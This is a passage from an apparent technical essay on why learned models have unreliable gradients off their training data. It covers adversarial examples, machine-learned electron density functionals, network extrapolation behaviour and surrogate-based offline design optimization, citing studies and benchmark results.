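A steep slope away from the data makes a classifier easy to fool. Suppose a positive output means "cat", and the classifier outputs 3 for some image, with an off-manifold slope of 0.47. If the slope stayed constant, a step of about 6.4 in the right direction would bring the output down to zero. If the image has 100,000 numbers and the training data never vary in 90% of the directions, that step would change each number by only about 0.02 on average, which a person might not notice.

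The slope changes as the input moves, because hidden units switch on and off, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that a small step can change the class. They move the input along the leftover weights of the units that count toward the other class, and against those of the units that count toward the current one. The same direction works for every input in the data subspace, and only the length of the step varies. The proof requires far more unused directions than hidden units, over 65,000 for a network with 100 hidden units and 100,000 input dimensions. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their technique.

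The theory fits the observation that adversarial images of letters and digits leave the data manifold at almost a right angle. But weights left over from random initialization cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, which may even make the same mistake. If the alteration exploited only one network's random starting weights, it should have little effect on a network with different ones.

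The essay discusses two other explanations. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks rely on fine patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. As evidence, they trained a network only on altered images, such as pictures of birds that had been changed so that a network would see bicycles, and that were labelled as bicycles. The newly trained network still classified ordinary images well. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors on ten million random points, but it misclassified some other points on the spheres. A network can therefore misclassify inputs that lie on the data manifold.

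An optimizer that uses a network's gradient has much the same effect as an attacker, though nobody intends it. It moves the input in the direction that changes the output fastest, and if that direction points away from the data, the input soon leaves the region where the network is accurate.

### Learning the energy of electrons

Physicists and chemists ran into this problem in 2011, when they tried to learn a formula that quantum chemistry has lacked for decades, one that gives the energy of a molecule's electrons in terms of their density. That energy largely determines the molecule's shape and reactions. The electron density $n(x)$ describes how the electrons are spread out in space. In 1964, Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the density alone determines the lowest possible energy, and that the true density minimizes the energy. With the formula, a chemist could start from a rough guess at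 the density and follow the gradient downhill to the true one.

A function whose input is a whole curve is called a functional, and its gradient is called a functional derivative. On a computer, the curve becomes a list of values at grid points, and the functional derivative becomes the ordinary input gradient times a constant.

The main difficulty is that nobody has a practical exact formula for the electrons' kinetic energy in terms of their density. Standard density functional theory avoids this problem by calculating a separate wave function, called an orbital, for each electron, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Orbital-free density functional theory uses the density alone, and its computing time can grow only in proportion to the size of the system. But it needs a very accurate approximation to the kinetic energy, because the kinetic energy is about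 as large as the total energy.

It also needs an accurate derivative. For electrons that don't repel one another, in a potential $v(x)$ that attracts them more strongly to some places than others, the true density satisfies

$$\frac{\delta T[n]}{\delta n(x)} = \mu - v(x)$$

where $T[n]$ is the kinetic energy and $\mu$ is a constant that keeps the number of electrons fixed. A functional with the right values but the wrong derivative will lead the search to the wrong density.

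Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning*, tried to learn $T[n]$ for a simple test problem with one to four such electrons in a one-dimensional box. The potential was the sum of three dips of random depth, width and position. They solved the equations numerically for 2,000 potentials and recorded each density at 500 grid points. Nine numbers specified each potential, so the densities lay on a surface of at most nine dimensions in a 500-dimensional space.

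After training on 100 one-electron examples, the model predicted the kinetic energy of new densities with an average error of 0.15 kilocalories per mole. With 200 examples, the error fell to 0.03. The average kinetic energy was 3,390 kilocalories per mole, and chemists generally regard an error below 1 as accurate. A standard approximation had an error of 217.

In *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals*, Li, Snyder and colleagues (2016) found that the derivative of their model, which predicts energy from density, oscillated wildly around the true derivative, and that more data did not improve it. When they followed this derivative in ordinary gradient descent, the density was badly distorted within a few steps. They traced the noise to the hundreds of directions that lead off the surface on which the densities lie. The training data contain no information about how the energy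 changes in those directions, and the errors from all of them add up.

Snyder and colleagues used kernel ridge regression rather than a neural network. This method predicts the energy of a new density from its similarity to each training density. It has no random starting weights, so the theorem of Melamed and colleagues cannot explain the model's noise. The model's derivative is a weighted sum of the differences between the training densities and the current one. The weights were around a million in size, some positive and some negative, and had to cancel almost exactly to give the right energies. The data enforce this cancellation only in directions where the training densities vary substantially. In other directions, whatever fails to cancel appears as noise in the derivative. Any flexible model can have this fault if its training data do not vary in some directions.

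### Searching only where the data vary

Snyder and colleagues made the search work by discarding the unreliable part of the derivative. At each step, they found the 30 training densities closest to the current one and used principal component analysis to find the five directions in which those densities varied most. For one electron, these directions accounted for 99.98% of the local variation. They then projected the derivative onto the five directions, and the result agreed very well with the true derivative.

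With this projection, the search found good densities. For one electron, the kinetic energy after the search was off by 3.0 kilocalories per mole on average, twenty times the model's error on exact densities, and by 46 in the worst case. For four electrons, the average error fell to 0.6.

Li and colleagues refined the method on the same data. The surface of densities is curved, so a step along a flat set of directions ends slightly off it. After each projected step, they moved the density back onto the flat approximation to the surface around its new position. They also gave more weight to closer training densities. These changes reduced the error for one electron from 3.0 to 1.4, and to 0.67 with 200 training densities.

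The best number of directions depends on the amount of training data. With 100 training densities, four or five directions worked best, and with seven, many searches failed. With 40 training densities and ten neighbours, four directions gave an average error of 12. Adding a fifth raised the average error to 23,000, and only 18% of the searches converged. The potentials had nine adjustable numbers, but 40 examples were too few to cover all nine directions well enough for the model to learn the slopes.

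Projection works here because every density in the test came from the same family of potentials as the training data, so the correct density lies on the surface and a search confined to the surface can reach it. An engineer looking for a wing unlike any existing one could similarly confine the search to directions in which existing wings vary. This would keep the surrogate's gradient more reliable, but it might exclude the best design.

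### Accurate networks that could not be optimized

Neural networks trained for the same purpose did no better. In *Density functionals from deep learning*, McMahon (2016) built a functional from an early kind of deep network. It accounted for 96% of the variation in kinetic energy on exact densities for four electrons, but 81% on densities that the search had found using the same functional. McMahon suggests that the model was flexible enough for the search to find densities whose kinetic energy the model underestimated.

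Costa, Scriva and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization*, examined the failure with far more data. They simulated a single atom in the random light pattern of a scattered laser beam and generated 150,000 examples, most of them for training. Their convolutional networks passed the density through many small filters, each producing its own version of the signal, called a channel. A standard network of this type accounted for 99.996% of the variation in kinetic energy ($R^2 = 0.99996$).

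Over 10,000 steps of gradient descent, this network's errors first shrank and then grew. The densities developed sharp false oscillations. The search had reached densities unlike any in the training data, and the network underestimated their energies so much that its predictions fell below the true minimum, which is physically impossible. Stopping early would have helped, but choosing the right moment to stop requires already knowing the answer.

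Costa and colleagues then changed the design so that each block of filters ended by averaging all its channels into one. With 260 channels, the new network had an $R^2$ of 0.99967, leaving about eight times as much variation unexplained as the standard network. But its search remained stable for all 10,000 steps and ended with an average energy error of about 0.2%, roughly twice the network's error on exact densities. Across the five networks they compared, $R^2$ did not predict how well the search worked.

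They say that averaging over an ensemble of models inspired the design. If the false slopes in different channels are independent, averaging should partly cancel them, reducing their size by a factor of the square root of the number of channels. This would explain why the densities became smoother as the number of channels increased from 60 to 260.

Averaging did not prevent the instability when the training data varied too little. When Costa and colleagues tried a version of Snyder's problem in a small box with hard walls, the training densities were all rather alike, and the instability returned. Enlarging the box or removing the walls let the densities vary more, and the instability disappeared.

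### Supplying the missing slopes

In Snyder's problem, the missing derivatives were available. The equation for the true density gives the derivative of the kinetic energy as $\mu - v(x)$, and the potential $v(x)$ is known for every training example, so the derivative is known at all 500 grid points, apart from a constant that has no effect when the number of electrons is fixed. Snyder and colleagues noted that every conventional calculation produces a functional derivative as well as an energy.

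del Mazo-Sevillano and Hermann (2023), in *Variational principle to regularize machine-learned density functionals*, used this information to train a neural network. Besides the error in the energy, their training criterion penalizes the gradient of the total energy at the true density, which ought to be zero. An ordinary search, with no projection, then worked on Snyder's problem. The average errors in total energy were 0.10, 0.26 and 0.48 kilocalories per mole for two, three and four electrons. The projected search of Li and colleagues had given 0.44, 0.59 and 0.63 from the same number of examples.

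The method did less well on real atoms. Del Mazo-Sevillano and Hermann trained a functional on neutral atoms of the ten lightest elements, with no ions, and used it to calculate the energy needed to remove one electron. For six of the nine elements tested, the error was between about 80 and 475 kilocalories per mole, and for two the calculation gave no result. They then trained on 400 artificial atoms whose nuclear charges varied continuously. With the widest range of charges, every error fell below 5 kilocalories per mole. Matching the slopes at the training densities was enough only when those densities varied more.

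A search can also fail when the data vary in every direction. In *Learning Density Functionals from Noisy Quantum Data* (2023), Koridon, Frohnert and colleagues studied electrons on a ring of eight sites, each with its own random potential. The density in this system is a list of only eight numbers. Even with 1,000 exact training examples, some searches ended far from the right density, mostly when the potential was strong. No direction was missing from these data, so the cause was more likely a shortage of examples at the extremes.

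Work in 2025 and 2026 has moved on from one-dimensional boxes. *All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems* (2026), for example, deals with repeating structures of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. Stability remains a central concern, as the title of *Stable and Accurate Orbital-Free DFT Powered by Machine Learning* (2025) indicates.

*Surrogate Functionals for Machine-Learned Orbital-Free Density Functional Theory* (2026) proposes learning a substitute energy that has its minimum at the correct density but can differ from the true energy elsewhere. Training includes density searches, so it can correct the slopes at densities that a search reaches. The resulting functionals converge without a stabilizing step used in earlier methods. Avoiding that step matters because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the system's size, and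 the main advantage of orbital-free calculations is that they need little computation for large systems.

Correct slopes at the training densities do not always make a search stable. *Self-consistent orbital-free nuclear density functional theory* (2026) applies a learned functional to the protons and neutrons in an atomic nucleus, and fits its derivatives as well as its values. In a preliminary version, the search emptied the centre of the nucleus. Neither penalizing steep gradients nor using a finer numerical grid fixed this. The instability went away only after the fit included another penalty, designed to make the energy rise along a selected path.

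## What networks do far from their training data

A network learns the slope in a direction from data that vary in that direction, but only over the range the data cover. Beyond that range, its output tends to continue in a straight line or level off rather than become erratic, so its gradient is smooth but wrong.

### Why the slope freezes

Suppose an engineer trains a network of rectified linear units on $x^2$, using inputs between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$ the true slope is 2, and the network's last straight piece has a slope of about 2. With no data to fit beyond that point, the network typically continues along the line $2x - 1$. At $x = 10$ it predicts 19 with a slope of 2, while the true value is 100 and the true slope is 20. For any $x$ above 1, the value is wrong by $(x-1)^2$ and the slope by $2(x-1)$. More data between −1 and 1 would only bring the network's final slope closer to 2.

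Every ReLU network eventually becomes exactly linear along any ray. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give a short proof in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Each hidden unit is either active or inactive, and as long as none of them switches, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a convex region, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one forever. The whole input gradient is constant there, including its components in directions other than the ray's.

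The proof does not show how far out the last region begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more specific result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, trained on squared error. Their theorem assumes an idealized setting called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Let $tv$ be the input at distance $t$ from the origin in direction $v$. For any step $h > 0$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives

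$$\left|\frac{f\bigl((t+h)v\bigr) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \varepsilon \qquad \text{once } t \text{ is of order } \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The final slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. Going ten times as far out shrinks the guaranteed gap by about a factor of ten.

In practice the output becomes nearly linear much sooner. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and found that, just outside the data, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their predictions. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

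The final slope depends on which network training selects among the many that fit the data, not just on the choice of rectified linear units. In *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, Hong and Kratsios (2024) prove that for any finite set of points with one input, some network of these units passes through every point and is flat on both sides. Such a network could fit the samples of $x^2$ perfectly and predict 1 at $x = 10$.

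### Units that level off, and units that seem to

S-shaped units, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the sigmoid, level off at both ends. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a tanh network approaches a constant far from the data, and *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that tanh and sigmoid networks approach one exponentially fast. For a large input $z$, the slope of a tanh unit is about $4e^{-2z}$, which is 0.00018 at $z = 5$ and less than $10^{-8}$ at $z = 10$.

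The value at which such a network levels off has little to do with the true function. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, where the function equals 9 at both edges. Beyond the edges, the network's units saturated one by one, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Tanh and sigmoid networks can extrapolate badly even when the true curve levels off. Soil under a load settles quickly at first and then ever more slowly. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes three networks fitted to the first two years of settlement, each with an error of about 2 to 3 millimetres. By year 10, the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted about 60 millimetres, which was 39% too little. Their slopes were nearly zero, although the soil was still settling. The network of rectified linear units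 predicted too much settlement, and its predictions kept growing in a straight line.

Many recent networks use the GELU, a smooth relative of the rectified linear unit. A single GELU grows in a straight line on one side and flattens to zero on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to do the same. Rocha and colleagues found that it usually grows on both sides. A unit with a positive input weight grows to the right, and a unit with a negative one grows to the left. The simplest pair adds up to

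$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) + \mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum therefore approaches $|x|$.

Their trained network had 64 units, 34 with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Its slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100, while the true value of $x^2$ is 40,000 and its slope is 400. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 had outputs that grew on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its output flattened on the left. Just outside the data, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so a test at moderate distances would have made it look like the safest choice.

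### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier has one output per class and converts these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with a function called the softmax. Hein and colleagues showed that straight-line growth makes such a classifier nearly certain far from its data. With two classes, if the gap between the outputs is $a + sr$ at distance $r$ along a ray, the probability of the leading class is

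$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + sr)}}$$

With $a = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, this is 99.3% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 20. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

The gradient of this probability is $s\,p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.125 at the start of the ray to about 0.00002 at a distance of 20. So the same network can have a constant slope in its raw outputs and a vanishing slope in its probabilities.

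Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR10. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the allowed range. But after they moved the values back into that range, over 98% of the inputs still received a confidence above 95%.

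### Drift toward the best constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a quite different pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift toward the best constant guess, the single answer that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. This is the average training label for squared error, and the class frequencies in the training data for a classifier.

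They tested eight datasets of images and text. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as noise in small photographs or blur in pictures of faces whose age the network had to estimate. Others were natural:

- from photographs to sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object
- from product pictures to clip art
- from skin lesions in one country's patients to those in another's
- from one group of people writing product reviews to another.

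To measure each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the best constant guess. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three training criteria. (For the reviews, they kept only new examples that the network misclassified, which may have strengthened the trend.)

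Kang and colleagues attribute this behavior to the biases, the constants that each layer adds after multiplying its inputs by weights. In their account, training makes the weights respond strongly to the few patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the biases would produce if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant guess. Networks that also predicted their own uncertainty predicted higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, so a shrinking of all outputs toward zero would not explain the results.

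Predictions did not always drift toward the constant. Adversarial images of digits produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits, and predictions further from the constant. Speckled noise on faces also moved age predictions away from the constant, toward higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They do not yet know how to predict when the drift will occur.

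If predictions approach a constant, their average slope over long distances must approach zero. But a nearly constant output can still have small ripples with steep slopes, and Kang and colleagues measured predictions, not slopes. The adversarial exception also suggests that the drift toward a constant may be least dependable for inputs an optimizer finds, since these can resemble adversarial ones.

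### When each pattern applies

An input can be unfamiliar because it is larger than anything in the training data, or because it is a different kind of input of about the same size. Hein and colleagues and Xu and colleagues studied inputs that grow without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly studied images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, and their theory assumes inputs of limited length. The digit classifier of Hein and colleagues is consistent with both accounts. Its average confidence was 99% on digits and 46% on smoothed noise, but modestly scaling up random noise raised its confidence to almost 100%. The drift toward lower confidence can also be weak. Their CIFAR10 classifier was still 83% confident on noise.

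Layer normalization also affects how a network behaves far from its training data. Many networks include it, and it rescales the values in a layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a distant input makes all these values ten times larger, the rescaling cancels the increase. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that if an infinitely wide network has at least one such layer and is trained to convergence, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays bounded however distant the input. This forces the average slope over long distances toward zero, as the drift toward a constant does.

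A bounded output can be more accurate, too. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with and without normalization were about equally accurate on small proteins, but on large ones the normalized networks accounted for 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for the ordinary network. They do not present normalization as a solution to extrapolation, because the correct output sometimes keeps rising outside the training range.

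A surrogate with a few physical inputs, an unbounded output and no normalization will therefore most likely extrapolate in a straight line outside its training data. Rocha and colleagues limit their account of growing errors to networks of this type. Transformers commonly use GELU units but also use normalization, so the measurements on small GELU networks do not carry over to them directly. Rocha and colleagues add that reverting to a constant may be more dangerous than growing errors, because a plausible mid-range value raises less suspicion than an extreme one.

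### Whether extrapolation requires an exact formula

Training data alone cannot determine how a function should continue outside the range of the data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares $\sin x$ with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two differ by at most 0.007, and at $x = \pi$ their slopes are −1 and −0.98. With a little noise in the data, no test inside that range could tell them apart. At $x = 3\pi$, however, the sine is 0 with a slope of −1, while the polynomial is about 796 with a slope of about 856. Choosing between them requires something other than the data, such as a choice of units or of the features supplied to the network.

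Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. An approximation, however accurate, is reliable only where the data have calibrated it. They present this as a criterion that fits the known successes and failures, not as a theorem.

Networks do extrapolate well in some cases. A network of rectified linear units can represent $|x|$ exactly, and if the training data include the corner at zero, it extrapolates with almost no error. If the target is a sawtooth with fifty teeth and the data cover only three, the same kind of network fails, because the other corners lie outside the data. Xu and colleagues proved that, in an idealized setting, a network given enough data learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction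 from the origin. In experiments, holding one input constant or restricting some inputs to positive values made extrapolation much worse.

Graph networks show how a suitable design can extend this to nonlinear problems. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest routes by repeating the step

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\bigl[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\bigr]$$

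where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to town $u$ using at most $k$ roads, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road from $v$ to $u$. Xu and colleagues built the minimum into a network, which then had to learn only the addition. It extrapolated well to graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and road lengths, whereas a network that summed over neighbours did not. They also improved predictions of bodies moving under gravity, at unfamiliar masses and distances, by supplying the inverse-square term as an input.

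These cases support the view that structure matters, but not that it must be exact. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a network with approximately correct weights still performs an approximate Bellman–Ford step. If a fitted line has a slope of 2.02 and the true slope is 2, its gradient is only 1% off at any distance from the training data. The normalized protein networks also made useful predictions without containing the true law.

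Rocha and colleagues would reply that accuracy on one set of tests does not make a model exact. They would consider their criterion refuted only if a model exactly matched a process that is not piecewise linear, and the match did not degrade under shifts chosen to break the model. That standard makes the criterion nearly true by definition. A model can fall far short of it and still be accurate enough for someone who needs a gradient within a few percent.

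A network's structure can also make some entries of its gradient correct but not others. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin in a plane. Networks that received only $r$ stayed accurate at new angles, with an error of about 0.05, because their derivative with respect to angle is exactly zero by design. At new radii their error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

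### Agreement between networks that are all wrong

Comparing networks trained from different random starts can reveal slopes left over from initialization. It reveals much less far along a direction in which the data vary, because all the networks have learned the same trend and continue it. On the $1/r^2$ problem, the ordinary networks disagreed at new radii by only 9% of their error.

Rocha and colleagues also trained six networks on $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, with 1,200 points at distances from 1 to 2.2 from the centre, and tested them at distances up to 4. The true function stays between −1 and 1, but the networks' average error was above 4, and they disagreed with one another by only about a quarter of that.

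Distance from the training data gave a better warning of errors, though Rocha and colleagues count part of it as a false alarm. A program that searched for formulas had recovered the true function from the same data. Because the function repeats, the formula and the training data together determine the answers to 56% of the distant queries, and these queries were on average further from the data than the other distant queries. The warning was a false alarm only for someone who had the formula. The neural networks were just as wrong on these queries as on the others, so the warning was correct for their users.

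### Frozen, vanishing and misleading gradients

Suppose the quality of a design is $x - x^2/8$, which peaks at $x = 4$, and the data cover only values of $x$ from 0 to 1. Beyond $x = 1$, a network of rectified linear units continues with a constant slope of about 0.75. This slope never reaches zero, so an optimizer that follows it passes the peak and stops only at a limit that the engineer has set. At $x = 10$, the predicted quality is about 7.6, but the true quality is −2.5.

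With a tanh network, the slope shrinks toward zero instead. Optimization software often stops when the gradient is close to zero, so it may report an optimum where the network has levelled off. Checking the slope on both sides of the reported point helps to tell the two apart, because the slope changes sign at a real peak and stays near zero on a plateau.

A misleading gradient is harder to recognize, because it has an ordinary size and varies from place to place as a real one would. Rocha and colleagues also fitted $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ with a network of sine units, which seem well suited to the problem. Its training loss was 10 to 100 times lower than that of a network of rectified linear units. At radii outside the training data, the sine network's error was still between 1.1 and 1.3, larger than the height of the waves.

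## Optimizing an input against a learned objective

An optimizer that follows a network's gradient determines which inputs the network receives next. It moves toward inputs with high predicted scores, and some of those scores are high only because the network's predictions are wrong.

### How a search ends up where the surrogate is wrong

Consider a design with one adjustable number $x$ and a true quality of $2x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 1$ with a value of 1. An engineer has measurements only for $x$ between 0 and 0.8. A network of rectified linear units fits them well and then continues in a straight line, with the slope of 0.4 that it learned at the edge:

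$$\hat f(x) = 0.96 + 0.4\,(x - 0.8)$$

The optimizer starts from the best measured design, $x = 0.8$. With a step size of 0.1, it raises $x$ by 0.04 each time. After five steps it reaches the true optimum, but it continues because the surrogate's slope there is still 0.4. After ten steps the true quality has fallen back to its starting value of 0.96. After 55 steps $x$ is 3 and the surrogate's predicted quality has risen at every step, reaching 1.84, while the true quality is −3.

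Beyond 0.8 this surrogate overestimates the quality by $(x - 0.8)^2$. If it had sloped downward, it would have underestimated the designs just past 0.8, and the optimizer would have stayed where it was and lost only 0.04. An underestimate can make the search miss a better design, but it cannot lead the search to a worse one. Errors that average zero over random inputs therefore do not average zero over the inputs that a search reaches. With thousands of adjustable numbers, the surrogate might also predict a false improvement in far more directions. The density searches of Costa and colleagues failed in this way, ending at energies below the true minimum.

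### Designing from a fixed set of measurements

The problem is most severe when nobody can test a design until the search is over. Researchers call this setting offline model-based optimization. It arises with proteins, drugs, materials and robots, where each test may require laboratory work or a long simulation. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect designs that someone has already tested, with their scores.
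2. Train a surrogate to predict the score from the design.
3. Start from known designs and take a fixed number of steps along the surrogate's gradient.
4. Build or simulate the resulting designs to find their true scores.

Most comparisons of methods use Design-Bench, a collection of such problems. In two of its tasks, Ant and D'Kitty, the goal is to choose the body dimensions of a walking robot, which are 60 numbers for Ant and 56 for D'Kitty. Another task is to find a superconductor that works at a high temperature, and two more are to find DNA sequences of 8 or 10 letters that bind strongly to a particular protein. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst design and 1 is the best in a larger dataset that the methods cannot see, so a new design can score above 1.

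*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 methods on these tasks, and *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) added another. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the best design's score, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters |
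|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the training data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| CMA-ES | 1.712 | 0.725 | 0.463 | 0.944 | 0.641 |
| Conservative objective models | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| Gradient matching | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 |
| Ranking loss | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 |
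| Ranking loss, top designs emphasized | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 |

On Ant, plain gradient ascent produced designs that scored less than half as high as the best design it had been given. CMA-ES also searches a surrogate trained by ordinary regression, but it tests random variations instead of following the gradient. It averaged 1.712 on Ant, though its results varied widely between runs. The values of such a surrogate can evidently lead to good robots that gradient ascent misses. On D'Kitty, gradient ascent did better than CMA-ES, so neither kind of search is generally safer.

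These scores slightly overstate how well every method performs, because they count only the best of 128 attempts. In another set of tests, plain gradient ascent's best 8-letter sequence scored 0.954, while its median sequence scored 0.510. The superconductor scores are less reliable than the others because they come from a learned model that some researchers consider too inaccurate for a main comparison.

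### A bound on the loss

*Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) shows how much worse a search can do when it follows a wrong gradient. It compares two searches that start from the same design and take $m$ steps of size $\lambda$, one following the true gradient and the other the surrogate's. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two gradients at any input, $\ell$ the steepest slope of the true function, and $\mu$ the fastest rate at which its slope changes.

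At each step, the error in the surrogate's gradient moves the searches apart by at most $\lambda\delta$. The searches are also at different points by then, where the true gradients themselves differ, and this multiplies the existing distance by at most $1 + \lambda\mu$. Adding up these effects over $m$ steps gives a limit on the final distance. The true scores can differ by at most $\ell$ times as much:

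$$\text{loss} \ \le\ m\,\lambda\,\ell\,(1 + \lambda\mu)^{m-1}\,\delta$$

If the step size is at most $1/m$, the factor in front of $\delta$ stays below $\ell e^{\mu}$ no matter how many steps the search takes. The surrogate's values do not appear in the formula. A surrogate whose predictions are all too high by exactly 100 has a $\delta$ of zero, so its error does not affect the search.

The bound is far too loose to predict the loss. In the example above, with $x$ limited to the range from 0 to 3, $\ell$ is 4, $\mu$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 4.4. For 55 steps of size 0.1, the bound is about 1.8 million, while the real loss is 4. An engineer with only offline data could not calculate the bound, because $\delta$ depends on the true gradient everywhere. The bound is also relative to a search with the true gradient, which may stop at a minor peak. Taking almost no steps makes the bound almost zero,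 but then the design hardly improves.

### Matching gradients that nobody has measured

The bound suggests training the surrogate to have the right gradient, but the data contain only scores. Hoang and colleagues get around this with pairs of designs. If designs $x$ and $x'$ have scores $z$ and $z'$, the true gradient along the straight line between them must add up to the difference $z' - z$. Their method, MATCH-OPT, penalizes the surrogate when its gradient does not:

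$$\Bigl(z' - z - (x' - x)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla \hat f\bigl(x + t(x'-x)\bigr)\,dt\Bigr)^2$$

It takes its pairs from sequences of designs with rising scores, which resemble the path a search would take, and adds the usual penalty on prediction errors.

This method is similar to ordinary training. The integral term equals $\hat f(x') - \hat f(x)$, so the method penalizes the difference between the surrogate's errors at two points. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues, 2025) uses this simplification in its own version of the method. Averaged over all pairs of training designs, the penalty is exactly twice the variance of the error, which is the mean squared error minus the part due to a constant offset. Any further benefit must come from how the pairs are chosen. Momeni and colleagues pair each point only with its nearest neighbours,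 which makes the training criterion sensitive to slopes over short distances. Neither version can supply a slope in a direction in which the data never vary, because $x' - x$ has no component in that direction.

Hoang and colleagues tested the gradients directly on a four-dimensional function. MATCH-OPT and ordinary regression had equal gradient errors on inputs from the training distribution, and MATCH-OPT had smaller errors on inputs from narrower distributions. The narrower distributions have the same centre as the training data, so these inputs lie in the middle of the data. Hoang and colleagues call them out of distribution, but the test provides little evidence about gradients beyond the edge of the training data.

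In one comparison across six design tasks, MATCH-OPT had the best average rank of ten methods, although it came first on only one task. In another, by Tan and colleagues, it placed fifth of 22 methods by average rank. Its score on the 8-letter DNA task also differed between the two studies, at 0.977 in one and 0.824 in the other.

Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* that the method struggles with small datasets. To address this, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that favours smooth functions, and vary its settings to generate many functions that resemble the data. They search up and down each function, train the surrogate to match the gradients that the functions have in common, and then fine-tune it on the real measurements. With small datasets, this approach found better designs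 than the methods they compared it with. The extra gradients come from an assumption of smoothness, so they should help only where the true function is also smooth.

### Lower predictions and flatter models

Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models in 2021 to reduce overestimates. During training, the software runs a few steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate and penalizes high predictions at the points it reaches. In the one-dimensional example, this would lower the line beyond 0.8, and the search would stop near the edge of the data with a quality of about 0.96.

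It would stop there even if the true quality kept rising. The table shows both effects. Compared with plain gradient ascent, conservative models raised the Ant score from 0.273 to 0.916 and the D'Kitty score from 0.853 to 0.949. On superconductors, where plain ascent already improved on the data, they lowered the score from 0.510 to 0.460.

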